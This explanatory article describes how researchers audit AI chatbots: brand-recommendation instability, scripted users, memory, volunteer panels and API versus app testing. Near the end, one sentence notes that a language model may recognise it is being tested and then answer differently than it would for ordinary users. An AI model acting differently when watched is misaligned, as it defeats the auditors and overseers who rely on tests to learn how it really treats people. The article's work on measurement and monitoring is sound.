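SparkToro, a marketing research company, tested whether the lists of brands that AI tools recommend are stable enough to track. According to Momentic, a marketing agency, 600 volunteers put 12 prompts to several AI tools and pasted the replies into forms. One prompt asked for the best chef's knives under $300. Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query* reports that the volunteers ran the prompts 2,961 times. The chance that ChatGPT or Google's AI search would name the same brands in two answers was less than 1 in 100. MediaPost puts the chance of the same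 brands in the same order at about 1 in 1,000.

A version of MozCast for chatbots would therefore report large changes every day. Search Engine Land concluded from the study that a tracker selling movements in AI rankings "is selling fiction". MozCast had false alarms, but most of the top ten search results stayed in place on an ordinary day.

The share of answers that mention a brand was steadier than the brand's position, so it is the more promising measure, but it still needs a large sample. If a chatbot names a brand in 60% of its answers, a tracker that collects 100 answers has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. Distinguishing 60% from 65% would take roughly 750 answers per measurement. A tracker that collects one answer a day will show the brand appearing and disappearing even if the chatbot names it at the same rate throughout.

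SparkToro ran the study with the founder of Gumshoe.ai, a startup that sells AI tracking and so benefits if some form of tracking works. The finding that rankings are unstable is easier to trust because it goes against the industry's interests. How much of the instability is random is less clear, because the study compared answers from different volunteers, who presumably had different locations and chat histories. Duplicate requests from the same account would have separated the chatbot's randomness from personalization. Search Engine Land lists other unanswered questions, including how many prompts represent a market and whether an API gives the same answers that real users get.

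### Scripted users and chatbot memory

The simplest way to imitate different users is to add a sentence about the user to the question. Cen and colleagues did this with statements such as "I am a Democrat" or "I am Hispanic". GPT-4o's answers varied most with the stated political party, while Gemini 1.0 Pro's changed a lot with almost any description. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to a healthcare question covered much the same topics for a supposed Democrat and a supposed Republican, but the Republican's answer put more emphasis on Republican priorities, such as health savings accounts.

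This design controls the input perfectly, but few people introduce themselves to a chatbot this way. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, simulated longer exchanges. They took 40 questions from Reddit and had a language model play the user in 15 styles, such as argumentative or emotional. They tested five chatbots, each with and without an instruction to be persuasive, for a total of 6,000 conversations.

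Without that instruction, all but three of 7,657 chatbot replies contained at least one persuasive technique, most often an appeal to logic. The figure for popular human replies on Reddit was 63.4%. The gap may be smaller than it looks, since a long reply has more room for techniques than a short comment, and the definition is broad enough to include giving reasons. The researchers also used another language model to label the replies. The user's style had little effect on which techniques appeared, but the subject mattered a lot. In conversations about mental health, 53.1% of chatbot replies used encouragement, compared with 19.6% overall.

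Scripted users work on chatbots, and auditors can create them far more easily than on X, where hundreds of accounts failed verification. But these studies imitated a user within a single conversation, and chatbots increasingly use information stored from earlier conversations. OpenAI added a memory feature to ChatGPT in 2024, and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and others followed, according to Metaxa and Engler. Memory can include a user's name, job, location, preferences and past chats.

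Auditors could test the effect of a chatbot's memory the way the Northeastern team tested Google, by comparing accounts with different histories and using a duplicate account as a control. Those histories had almost no effect on Google's results, but companies add memory to chatbots in order to change the answers. Memory also makes repeated testing harder. On Google, the carry-over effect from earlier searches disappeared after ten minutes, whereas a chatbot may store yesterday's test question indefinitely. Cen and colleagues concluded that studying consumer chatbots would have required new accounts every day, which they could not afford. AI Watchman sends each prompt separately through an API, so it doesn't test memory either.

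Others have tested chatbots in one-off audits. Metaxa and Engler cite a 2025 test in which the BBC gave four chatbots its own news stories and asked about them, and 19% of the answers introduced factual errors. Cen and colleagues cite surveys in which chatbots often answered election questions wrongly or misquoted their sources. In the week before the 2024 British election, 13% of eligible voters used chatbots for election information. One-off audits can reveal a serious problem, but they can't show whether the answers were getting better or worse as the vote approached.

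### Panels and donated conversations

Scripted questions don't show what people actually ask. To learn that, researchers need users who agree to share their conversations. Metaxa and Engler describe existing efforts to save such conversations as isolated and limited in time. The National Internet Observatory has started to include conversations with AI systems in its standing panel. SparkToro's volunteers also donated the answers they received, but the company had assigned the questions.

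A panel study would face a stronger form of the problem Robertson and colleagues met in Google Search, which is working out why users see different results. If Republicans and Democrats receive different answers about a candidate, they may have worded their questions differently, the chatbot may have used stored information about their politics, or the answers may vary by chance. Researchers could separate these causes by sending each donated question twice from an account with no history. If the two new answers resemble each other much more than they resemble the original, memory or the user's settings probably affected the original. Researchers would have to run this test soon after the original conversation, before the company updated the model.

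Repeating a user's questions from a new account works best for the first question in a conversation. The user's second question responds to a particular answer, and the new account will have received a different one. With an API, researchers can supply the original exchange up to that point, though that exchange would not include any hidden instructions the app had added.

People also tell chatbots about their health, relationships and work in much more detail than they would type into a search box. Volunteers are likely to withhold those conversations, and replacing names with numbers does little to protect privacy when the text itself describes someone's life. A panel may therefore represent questions about elections well but represent poorly the private advice that matters most to users.

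### The model and the product

People who monitor language models can avoid most of the obstacles that search auditors faced by using a paid API, although providers' terms still restrict some questions. Providers also have less reason to change the API without notice, because paying customers depend on it.

The drawback of testing through the API is that most people use an app. Cen and colleagues warn that hidden instructions, filters and further training often make a chatbot behave differently from the model behind the API. Dai and colleagues tried to account for this by counting a page as blocked in ChatGPT if either the model refused it or the moderation endpoint flagged it. This is a sensible approximation based on earlier research, but it could become inaccurate if OpenAI changed how the app combines the two. The drop in refusals they measured in August 2025 was also partly due to their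 replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 in the calculation.

*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) argues that testing each part of an AI system separately misses how the parts affect one another. In its example, an employee tells a company's support chatbot that they feel overwhelmed. A database supplies the employee's recent messages about deadlines, a classifier labels the situation a crisis, and the chatbot responds with an emergency plan. Testing the language model alone would not predict this response. Testing the finished product would reveal it, but not which part caused it.

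Monitors can at least measure the gap between the app and the API by having a few people type the same 50 questions into the app every month and comparing the answers with those from the API. A growing gap would be a sign that the API results no longer represent what users see.

The API also offers a check that search auditors lacked. Companies often sell both a dated version of a model, which should stay the same, and a name that always points to the latest version. A monitor can send the same questions to both. If only the latest version's answers change, the company has probably updated it. If the dated version's answers also change that day, the monitor should suspect its own software first.

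Generated text is also harder to compare than search results. A search auditor can count matching links, but researchers studying a language model have to decide what counts as a change in its answers. Dai and colleagues used lists of phrases, while Cen and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to judge which candidate an answer favoured. The results may change if the judging model does, but researchers who save every answer can score the whole series again with the same model. The advice to save complete result pages therefore applies even more strongly to language models.

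### Which of these problems did search already have?

Metaxa and Engler argue that language models are hard to study because they are dynamic, ephemeral, embedded and personalized. They conclude that researchers need permanent monitoring systems in addition to one-off audits. They acknowledge that other systems share these attributes, and search had most of them by 2013.

| Attribute | Was it true of search? | What is different about language models |
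|---|---|---|
| Dynamic: answers change | Yes, through constant updates and noise | Random variation affects nearly every answer, even when the model has not changed |
| Ephemeral: nobody can recover past answers | Yes, unless somebody saved the page | Dated versions let researchers recover some past behaviour for a limited time |
| Embedded: the system is part of a larger product | Partly, since result pages also contain maps and ads | One model can run inside many products with different instructions and filters |
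| Personalized: users get different answers | Yes, but mostly by location | Memory can draw on everything a user has told the chatbot |

Another difference is that a language model may itself recognise that it is being tested, and its answers may then not show how it treats ordinary users.

Metaxa and Engler support their case for monitoring with AI Watchman's findings on Israel and abortion and the shifts that Cen and colleagues recorded. Missing data, too few repeats or the researchers' own software could explain several of these results. Metaxa and Engler's point about lost baselines is more persuasive. Nobody can find out what ChatGPT's app told voters in October 2024 unless somebody recorded its answers at the time. Dated API versions are only a partial substitute, because in 2023 OpenAI kept them available for just a few months, and they didn't include the app's own instructions or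 filters.
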